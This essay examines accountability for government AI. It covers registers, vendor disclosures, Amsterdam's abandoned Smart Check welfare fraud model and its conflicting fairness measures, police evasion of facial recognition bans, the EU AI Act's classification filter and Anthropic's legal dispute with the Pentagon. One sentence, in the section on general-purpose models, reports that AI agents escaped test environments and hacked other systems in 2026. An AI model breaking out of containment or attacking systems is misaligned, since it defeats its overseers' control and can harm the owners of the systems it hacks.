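The Netherlands has had a national register of government algorithms since December 2022. Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied how Dutch organisations use it, and *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises her findings. More than half of the municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, although the government had funded a method for carrying one out, FRAIA. Oversight bodies and campaign groups, the readers most likely to act on the entries, said the information was of limited use to them.

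As in New York, a missing entry is ambiguous, because a small municipality may have no algorithm worth listing. The choice of what to list can be more informative. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who found that the city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial administrative uses and left out the systems that people worry about most, such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

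The one benefit Nieuwenhuizen found was that civil servants who filled in an entry had to think about why they were using the system, what legal basis they had and how they managed its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Selbst expected impact assessments to do more for outsiders than for developers' thinking, but the Dutch registers seem to have affected officials more than outsiders.

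Germany has no federal AI register. Peljto and colleagues audited two national platforms that publish information about AI, using a checklist from a 2025 proposal for a register. They found gaps in several areas, particularly in the documentation of training data and in risk assessments. The same system also sometimes appears on different platforms under different names. The gaps are unsurprising, since neither platform was set up to meet the checklist and one is called a marketplace of AI possibilities. The audit shows that the platforms can't substitute for a register, but not that German authorities are neglecting a duty, since reporting is not compulsory.

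The AI Act will require an EU database of high-risk systems, which could fill some of these gaps. But the public will not be able to see the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Prisoners, asylum seekers and people under police suspicion, who are among those with the most to lose from a bad system, will have to rely on regulators to read the entries.

### What vendors tell their government customers

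Government agencies buy most of their AI from private companies, so the quality of an agency's assessment often depends on what the vendor discloses. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Vendors usually have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list.

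Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for. Of the 39 FactSheets, 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data, offering phrases such as "collected with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21, of which 18 mentioned some measure of quality without giving a number. When a vendor did report a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, a buyer usually could not tell what the company had tested the product on.

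Vendors had little reason to write more. They told the interviewers that the FactSheet was a chance to stand out from competitors, and some answered the question about performance by saying how much staff time their product saves. They also worried about how competitors might use sensitive information. The coalition mainly checks FactSheets for completeness rather than accuracy, so a vendor can meet the requirement with promotional text.

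Some officials got better answers by treating the document as the start of a conversation. One said a vendor had answered honestly, if imperfectly, because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. This suggests that publication can make disclosures worse as well as better. A vendor may tell one customer in private about a weakness that it would never put in a public catalogue, but then other customers, and the people they use the product on, do not learn about it. An agency can avoid part of this trade-off by including in the contract a right to test the software, as Canadian departments must.

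### What goes with compliance

| | Duty | What researchers or auditors found | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City employers | Yearly bias audit, posted online | 18 audits among 391 employers | City department, mainly after complaints, with fines |
| Canadian federal departments | Published impact assessment for automated decisions | No reliable rate | Outside experts from Level II, and the Treasury Board at Level IV |
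| American federal agencies | Inventory, with extra questions on high-impact uses | 45% of high-impact systems in operation had no answer on potential impacts | OMB compiles the answers |
| Dutch municipalities | Entry in the national register | More than half had registered nothing | No independent check of entries |
| Vendors in the GovAI Coalition | FactSheet | 21 of 39 gave no performance results | Coalition checks for completeness |

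These results cannot be used to rank the regimes, because the researchers counted different things. The regimes also differ in so many ways that a link between one feature and good compliance does not show that the feature caused it. A government that takes the subject seriously may appoint an enforcer and also fill in its forms properly, even if the enforcer has no effect on the forms.

The American inventories allow a slightly better comparison, because every agency faced the same rules in the same year. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same systems in both 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. Something inside each agency, perhaps its management or the number of staff assigned, mattered more than the wording of the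 duty, but researchers would need to study the agencies from the inside to identify it.

The wording of the questions probably matters too, because a government can get high completion rates by asking for less detail. In 2023, agencies had to describe their AI techniques in their own words, and 44% of entries named one. In 2025, they could choose from a fixed list, and 99% of entries named one. But a label like "computer vision" is less informative than the earlier descriptions, some of which named the specific method.

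New York's experience shows that an enforcer with the power to fine is not enough. DCWP had that power for two years, but it was the comptroller, another public body, that discovered how little the department was finding. Requiring employers to post their audits doesn't make anyone comply, but neither the comptroller nor the students could have checked without that rule.

Higher fines might deter employers from hiding bad results if the fines exceeded what an employer could lose in a discrimination case and if someone could detect the hidden audit. They could also encourage cheating. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution, where companies and the auditors they hired sometimes reported false data. Another option is to protect employers from lawsuits over results they publish, though no federal body has offered to do so. More employers might then post bad results, but applicants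 rejected by a biased tool could not use those results in court.

Access to the software affects the quality of an audit more than whether it takes place. A New York auditor can calculate impact ratios from lists of who applied and who was selected, without examining the software, and the law requires little more. To find out why a ratio is low, the auditor would need the vendor's cooperation.

Most of these regimes share a weakness, which is that organisations decide for themselves whether the full duty applies. New York employers decide whether their software counts as an automated tool, and American agencies decide whether a use is high-impact. In both places, deciding that it doesn't saves work and usually requires no public explanation. Providers that use the AI Act's filter to escape the high-risk rules will at least have to register their systems in the EU database. Researchers will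 then be able to see which organisations decided the rules did not apply to them, which they could not do in New York.

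## Does passing the tests make a disputed use acceptable?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city carried out most of the checks that employers in New York and agencies in Washington often left out. It assessed the model's effects on human rights, tested it for bias, took outside advice and ran a pilot. A council that represented benefit recipients still told the city to stop. People who would improve such systems and people who would forbid them disagree about whether good test results would have made this use acceptable.

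### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

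The city wanted a model to do the first review of applications in place of a caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, since people who receive benefits by mistake may have to pay them back.

Smart Check turned 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, into a risk score, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version did not use gender, nationality, age or postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model in which people can see how each piece of information affects the score. The city gave journalists the code when they asked for it, whereas the Dutch government had kept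 SyRI's risk model secret even from the court.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, lists a data protection impact assessment and the human rights assessment known in English as FRAIA. It also says that after the model flagged an application, one employee would decide whether it merited investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

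In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, advised Amsterdam to stop the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also thought the intrusion into applicants' privacy was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

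### How the bias disappeared and came back

The city first tried the model on about 11 months of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found a different pattern.

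To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. For the other applications, they did the reverse. The model therefore learned a weaker link between a migration background and a problem application. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

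During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the errors at each stage.

| | More likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
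| Corrected model, before the pilot | Neither | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra flags to a threshold based on the training data. More than half of the past cases in that data had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was too low. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

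The city gave a more favourable account in its own summary, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it is based on counts of correct and incorrect flags in eight demographic comparisons, while the city's summary gives no figures. But the journalists could not see individual records. They sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

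On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the women and 108 of the men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could easily fail to show whether the model is biased.

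In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

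### The same model under four measures of fairness

Amsterdam wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (the second row of the table below). Lighthouse Reports calculated three other common measures for the first model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
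| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but unfair to Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The measures conflict because the groups had different base rates. A group's base rate here is the share of its applicants whose applications merit investigation. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the test data.

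An improved model might have the same error rates in both groups, catching 60% of problem applications and wrongly flagging 30% of the others. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 282 of the 470 problem applications and 159 of the other 530, so 64% of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 360 of the 600 problem applications and 120 of the other 400, so 75% of its flags would be correct. An investigator would have more reason to believe a flag about a non-Dutch applicant than about a Dutch one, even though the error rates are equal.

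The earlier examples of the defendants and the two benefits offices involved the same conflict. If a model raises any false alarms and has the same error rates in two groups, its flags are equally reliable in both only when the groups' base rates match.

The conflict also affects risk scores that have no threshold. Suppose each score means the same thing in both groups, so that, for example, 56% of the people in each group who score 0.56 have a problem application. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate, *p*. Suppose also that, in both groups, people with a problem application score *a* on average and everyone else scores *b* on average. Then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, or *b* = *p*(1 − *a* + *b*). If the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, which means the model predicts perfectly.

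Amsterdam's chosen measure has the same limitation. The model would have passed if it had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group. But with these base rates, it would then have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate and 26% of the Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct form could reasonably call that unfair.

Better models can improve several measures of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. A perfect model would have flagged 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones. That gap of 13 percentage points is smaller than the first model's 18, and the other three rows of the table would have shown no gap. But even better models can't make every measure equal between the two groups while their base rates differ, so someone has to decide which inequality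 to accept.

The base rates are open to dispute because they depend on investigators' judgments about which applications merited investigation, and the city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the base rate for that group would be too high, and some of the model's mistakes would appear in the table as correct flags. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that the data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from how they were collected.

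### What a court would ask

Under Dutch law, a rule that appears neutral but particularly disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless its user can justify it. The user must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary, including that no less intrusive method would work. The law does not prescribe a measure of fairness. Weerts concludes that statistics can reveal a disadvantage but can never replace the judgment of whether it is justified.

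In an invented example from the report, software selects 60% of the men who apply for a job and 33% of the women. The employer points out that the men have more experience. Among experienced applicants, the software selects 80% of both sexes, and among inexperienced ones it selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Experience therefore explains most of the gap. But the figures don't show whether the job requires so much experience, and if it doesn't, the difference in experience doesn't justify the gap.

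Being selected for a check by a fraud model is legally a disadvantage, even if no penalty follows. So Amsterdam could not have defended Smart Check by pointing out that three employees would look at each case before anyone lost a benefit.

Weerts also interviewed 14 data professionals, mostly from Dutch public bodies. Some of their organisations use a decision tree to choose a fairness measure. Others first describe in plain language how the system could harm someone, then look for a measure that captures that harm. The second approach is easier to defend, because an organisation must be able to explain why a measure suits its particular system.

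### Five years of decisions at Barcelona's employment service

Even after an organisation chooses a measure, the result can depend on which stage of the process it examines. Galdón-Clavell's August 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment service covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit divided the process into seven stages and found that the service kept usable records for only some of them.

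| Stage | What the auditor could examine |
|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Salary, hours and sector |
| Service assigns it to an analyst | No basis for comparing analysts |
| Analyst chooses search terms | No record |
| Commercial platform searches for candidates | No access to the matching method, and no record of the filters used, which can include sex and age |
| Platform returns profiles | The people it matched, but not those it left out |
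| Analyst picks a shortlist | Rates for each group, without reasons |
| Employer interviews and hires | Recorded hires, which the service did not collect systematically |

The auditor also compared the people registered with the service to the city's labour force. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, but none appeared in the records. The service may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

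Overall, men and women seemed to do equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, though the hiring figures are among the least complete in the data. The service would have passed an audit that compared only these totals.

Outcomes differed by sex and country of origin at the earlier stages. The platform and analysts matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than men's, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Analysts then shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, but a slightly higher share of women than men for part-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27% of matched candidates but less than 15% of those shortlisted. Analysts also shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates and 5.8% of those from other EU countries. Galdón-Clavell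 treats this last comparison as provisional because many records lacked a country of origin.

The result of an audit also depended on when it was done. In 2017 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points, and by 2022 it was under 1.3. Over the same period the shortlisting rate for both sexes fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy.

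These figures do not establish discrimination. The data lack the information on candidates' skills and experience needed for the comparison in Weerts' example, and a quarter of the records omit the candidate's sex. But the figures do show that an overall pass gives little assurance to a woman of 50 who wants a full-time job.

### Ranking people for scarce help

Even if a model made no errors, an agency with more applicants than places would still have to decide how to use its scores. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) examine this decision separately from the model's quality. They compare two simple rules for sharing out places in housing, schools or healthcare.

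Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next. When it reaches a category that it cannot serve completely, everyone in that category has an equal chance of a place, and people in lower categories get nothing. Under weighted shares, each category, including the lowest, gets a fixed proportion of the places.

Moon and Guha apply both rules to the shelter population of a large North American city, using public data from October 2024. Families have priority over single adults, and neither rule uses refugee status. There are only enough homes for 5% of people. Strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, which makes refugees about 26% more likely to get a home. If families receive 70% of the homes and single adults 30%, the difference falls to 13%. The difference arises under both rules because refugees and other people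 are split differently between families and single adults, even though nobody has chosen to favour refugees.

Whether 5.5% against 4.4% is a serious inequality depends partly on how people measure it. An official may see a gap of only 1.1 percentage points, while a person waiting for a home may notice that others have a 26% better chance. The ratio can also change while the gap stays the same. If one group has a 40% chance of getting a place and another has a 1% chance, the first is 40 times as likely to get one. Adding one percentage point to each chance makes the first group only about 20 times as likely, though the gap is still 39 points.

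Moon and Guha chose the 70:30 split arbitrarily, and another split would give another result, so their example doesn't show that weighted shares are fairer. A seriously ill single adult might prefer a ranking by medical need to either rule. Lotteries and queues treat applicants more alike but are hard to defend when some people need help much more urgently than others. Each rule depends on a view about who deserves help first. A test can show an agency who will lose under each rule, but the agency or its elected superiors still have to choose one.

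Welfare investigations involve a similar choice, about who should bear suspicion. Amsterdam chose to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It could instead have minimised their total number, even if one group then faced more than its share, or checked a random sample of applicants. Random checks would probably find fewer errors but would not single anyone out.

### Did the safeguards work, or should the city never have tried?

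Supporters of quality control can fairly count Smart Check as a success. The city found bias before the model affected anyone, tried to correct it, and discovered in a limited pilot that the correction had not held. It stopped before the model could do harm on the scale of Michigan's MIDAS. The tests also showed that caseworkers were biased, a bias the city might never have measured if it had banned the model.

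Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, because the city now knew about their biases. Such biases are not unusual. Research cited by Weerts found that staff checking Dutch student grants were six times as likely to choose students with a non-European migration background for a home visit as students of Dutch or European origin. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

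Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it should never have tried. He warned in early 2023 that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole might leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off, and that the city would struggle to detect this. The results partly support his warning, because the correction for nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. His deeper objection was that a government should not use data about people's past to judge what they will do. Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization on similar grounds, but they would let an agency try to justify it.

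The failed pilot does not settle this disagreement. A higher threshold, better training data and another year might have produced a model that beat the caseworkers. The decision to stop was also not purely a result of testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted, and the alderman had asked for a certainty about discrimination that no model or caseworker could offer. A more useful standard would have been whether applicants fared better with the model than with the best available alternative. The pilot was poorly designed to test this because the model screened all the applications, leaving no caseworkers' decisions for comparison.

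If the pilot had gone well and the model had halved the number of needless investigations, the Participation Council's argument that Smart Check added little of value would have been weaker, and some members might have changed their minds. But the city would still have been scoring every applicant to find a small number of errors, and people could still have disagreed about whether that was proportionate. Good results also wouldn't have addressed the complaint about democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, after the city had worked on it for years. A vote at the start, on whether to profile applicants at all and which errors mattered most, would have answered that complaint better than any bias test.

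Test results are much more decisive when they are bad. Nearly everyone can agree to stop using a model that leads to more investigations but no more errors found. Good results answer some objections, but not those about intrusion, consent or who had the right to decide.

Passing the tests also doesn't show that the project was the best use of the money. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that a fraud model could be acceptable in some cases if an agency did it properly, but that the cost might make preventing fraud in the first place more sensible. IJmker suggested that Amsterdam could have hired people to talk to residents. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a program would also make mistakes, use personal data and need testing to find out whom it missed.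 But if it picked out the wrong person, nobody would search their bank statements or visit their home.

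## Do restrictions hold once they are drawn?

The strongest critics of Smart Check thought Amsterdam should not profile welfare applicants at all. If the city had made that a rule, people could still have evaded it. The developers could have called the model a sorting aid that fell outside the rule, or investigators could have asked another agency for its scores. A caseworker could have pasted an application into a general-purpose chatbot and asked whether it looked suspicious. Lawmakers who restrict AI have to deal with all of these possibilities.

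### Providers that classify their own systems

The AI Act's filter lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though organisations will use it in a sensitive area. FRA asked interviewees to classify their own systems, all of which its researchers had considered potentially high-risk. Some agreed, some disagreed and others could not decide. Interviewees sometimes gave different answers about the same system.

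A provider of software that assesses children's reading said the software met one of the filter's conditions, that it perform only a narrow procedural task, because it was a small part of a larger system. A deployer gave much the same reason. Nearly any software could meet the condition on that reasoning, since organisations seldom use a program in isolation. The reading software probably does not qualify for the filter anyway, because it evaluates individual children and the filter excludes systems that profile people.

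Other interviewees gave reasons that do not appear in the Act. One said their system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said that safeguards had already ruled out any risk. Some said that a person makes the final decision. But an interviewee who worked on software for social insurance applications admitted that this person might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion.

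FRA illustrates the risk with the software that identifies asylum applicants' dialects. A provider could call this a preparatory task, another of the filter's conditions, because an official still decides the case. But an uncorrected error could lead the official to refuse someone asylum. Outsiders would struggle to challenge the classification because the EU database entries for asylum, migration and law enforcement are not public and do not have to state which condition the provider relied on or why.

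A provider can also avoid the rules by arguing that its product is not AI. The Act covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their output, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some long-established statistical methods. One provider of employment software told FRA that this encourages companies to say they only use statistical regression, although regression tools can do just as much harm. This is harder to police than use of the filter because a company that says its product is not AI does not have to register anything.

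FRA held its interviews before the Commission had explained how it would interpret the filter. The law required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the draft would apply the filter to software that sorts documents, reorganises information or looks up regulations, as long as it does not assess the specific case. The asylum software would probably not qualify, because it assesses a particular applicant's speech. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that, under the draft, the filter does not cover complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. That should make it harder for a provider to argue that each part of a system is harmless by itself.

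Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines anyway. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

If providers abuse the filter, the Commission can delete any of its conditions, but it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary to protect people. It cannot gather much of that evidence before December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply. FRA's interviews record how people expected to read the law, which many were unsure about, but not how many systems will escape it.

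Older systems may be exempt for a different reason. As FRA described the Act in 2025, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private company therefore has a reason to buy software before the rules start and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

### Facial recognition in cities that restricted it

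American cities have a longer record of restricting AI. In 2019 San Francisco became the first to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition (Fortune, 2019). When The Markup (2021) examined 17 such bans less than two years later, police were saying they could still use the technology.

Police can get around a ban on facial recognition by asking another force to run the search. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, both of which have bans, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photographs of suspects through their software. San Francisco's police made at least five requests and Austin's made 13, according to Biometric Update. The San Francisco requests, some to the police in nearby Daly City and others to a regional intelligence centre, produced no matches.

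FindBiometrics reports that both forces said they would investigate, but that San Francisco's police said they had faced no consequences from the city. The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said officers had used "be on the lookout" flyers to share photographs. An officer elsewhere who receives a flyer can run the face through a database without a formal request, so the true number of searches may be higher.

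San Francisco has also narrowed its ban through a public vote, which is very different from officers evading the ban. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which allows the police to fly drones equipped with facial recognition, according to SFist (2024).

Police in New Orleans used live facial recognition through a private organisation, despite a city law that allows the technology in some investigations but forbids its use as a "surveillance tool". A former police officer runs the organisation, Project NOLA, which has a network of about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can recognise faces. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes how the network can alert officers the moment someone on its watch list walks past. The police used it secretly for two years. It played a part in dozens of arrests, and nobody told the people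 arrested that it had.

The police chief said she had paused the arrangement in April 2025, but emails obtained by a privacy researcher show officers still sending photographs to Project NOLA that November. The department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that sending a request did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology, presumes that the practice continues. That is plausible, but the emails run only to November 2025.

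Many of the checks on a police force do not apply to Project NOLA. Public-records laws generally do not cover it, it has no contract with the police that the city council could cancel, and its staff decide whom to put on the watch list. In one case described in the records, they added people who appeared on social media as associates of a suspected gang member. A law that restricts only what the police operate does not address these problems.

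Restraint has lasted better elsewhere. Chicago and Detroit bought similar live facial recognition systems but never switched them on, because officials realised how much opposition they would meet. Of three small jurisdictions that installed live cameras, two quickly backed down. The New Orleans council considered a law to endorse Project NOLA but declined to pass it. According to Stanley, no other American city has tried live facial recognition on its streets since Tampa's police did so in 2001 without identifying anyone on their database. Public opinion seems to have been the main restraint, since Chicago and Detroit held back without a court or regulator stopping them.

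### The European Union's own bans

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied only since February 2025, so their record is shorter than San Francisco's. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The number of fines will be a poor guide to whether the bans work, because it will exclude both companies that quietly withdraw a product for reading employees' emotions and companies that keep selling one unnoticed.

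The EU's ban on facial recognition covers live identification, which leaves some of the loopholes that police found in America. New Orleans officers also searched old recordings to see where suspects had been before a crime, and the EU normally classes such a search as high-risk, not prohibited. The Act tries to prevent an obvious evasion by treating identification after a short delay as live, but the police and the courts will have to work out how short the delay must be.

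The new bans on sexual images apply to providers as well as users, so a person who may not make such an image also cannot lawfully get it from a company that offers a nudification app in the EU. San Francisco could not close off this kind of workaround because it had no such power over the police in Daly City.

### One model with thousands of uses

Rules based on context depend on someone knowing the context. The developer of a fraud model knows that benefits offices will use it to look for fraud, but the developer of a general-purpose language model does not know whether the next user will ask for a poem, a summary of a medical file or a ranking of job applicants. Banning the model would stop all three uses, so if it is allowed, the restriction has to be applied somewhere else.

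Lawmakers can put the duty on the deployer, who knows the purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants would have to manage the system's risks, document it and test its accuracy. This puts the responsibility in the right place, but the employer cannot inspect the model's training data. It may not know that a manager is pasting CVs into the chatbot, and inspectors are even less likely to find out.

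A government could instead require approval before a developer releases a model. Regulators could test what the model can do and how reliably it refuses certain requests, and any safeguards they demanded would apply to every customer at once. This works well for harms that are visible in the output, such as a sexual image of a real person. It is less suited to harms that depend on the user's purpose, because a search party and a stalker could make much the same request for a list of the places someone visited last week. Drug approval has a similar problem, since regulators approve a drug for particular conditions but doctors may prescribe it for others.

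The user does not always choose where an AI system operates. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The supplier can also write limits into its terms of use. These can be more specific than a law, change faster, and apply in areas that lawmakers have not regulated. The AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the American military tested how well such terms hold against a powerful customer.

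### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, since 2024. The company gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

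The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out each side's reasons. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

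Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes a spokesman who said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should set the limit. The government had a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army needs to know that its tools will work. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the department.

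Anthropic refused the demand. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Each law led to a separate case, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
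| Result | For Anthropic on almost all claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The government punished the company for its public criticism | Enforcing limits on a product can be a supply-chain risk, whatever the motive |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She pointed out that the day after the department completed the designation, a senior department official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

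Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The 2018 law concerns people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control something skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is able and willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

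CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling treats ordinary licence terms like sabotage and will make technology companies wary of defence work. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. A supplier can still write limits into a contract with the department, but if it enforces them it now risks losing the business of the department and of other defence contractors.

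The September ruling may not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

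Even a complete victory in court would not make the two limits secure. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The government's version of the model recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block any requests. Judge Lin's ruling would also leave the department free to buy a model from a company that had never asked for such limits. Anthropic kept to its restriction, but a supplier's terms can cover only its own product. Congress would have to pass a law to rule out a use for every model the military buys.

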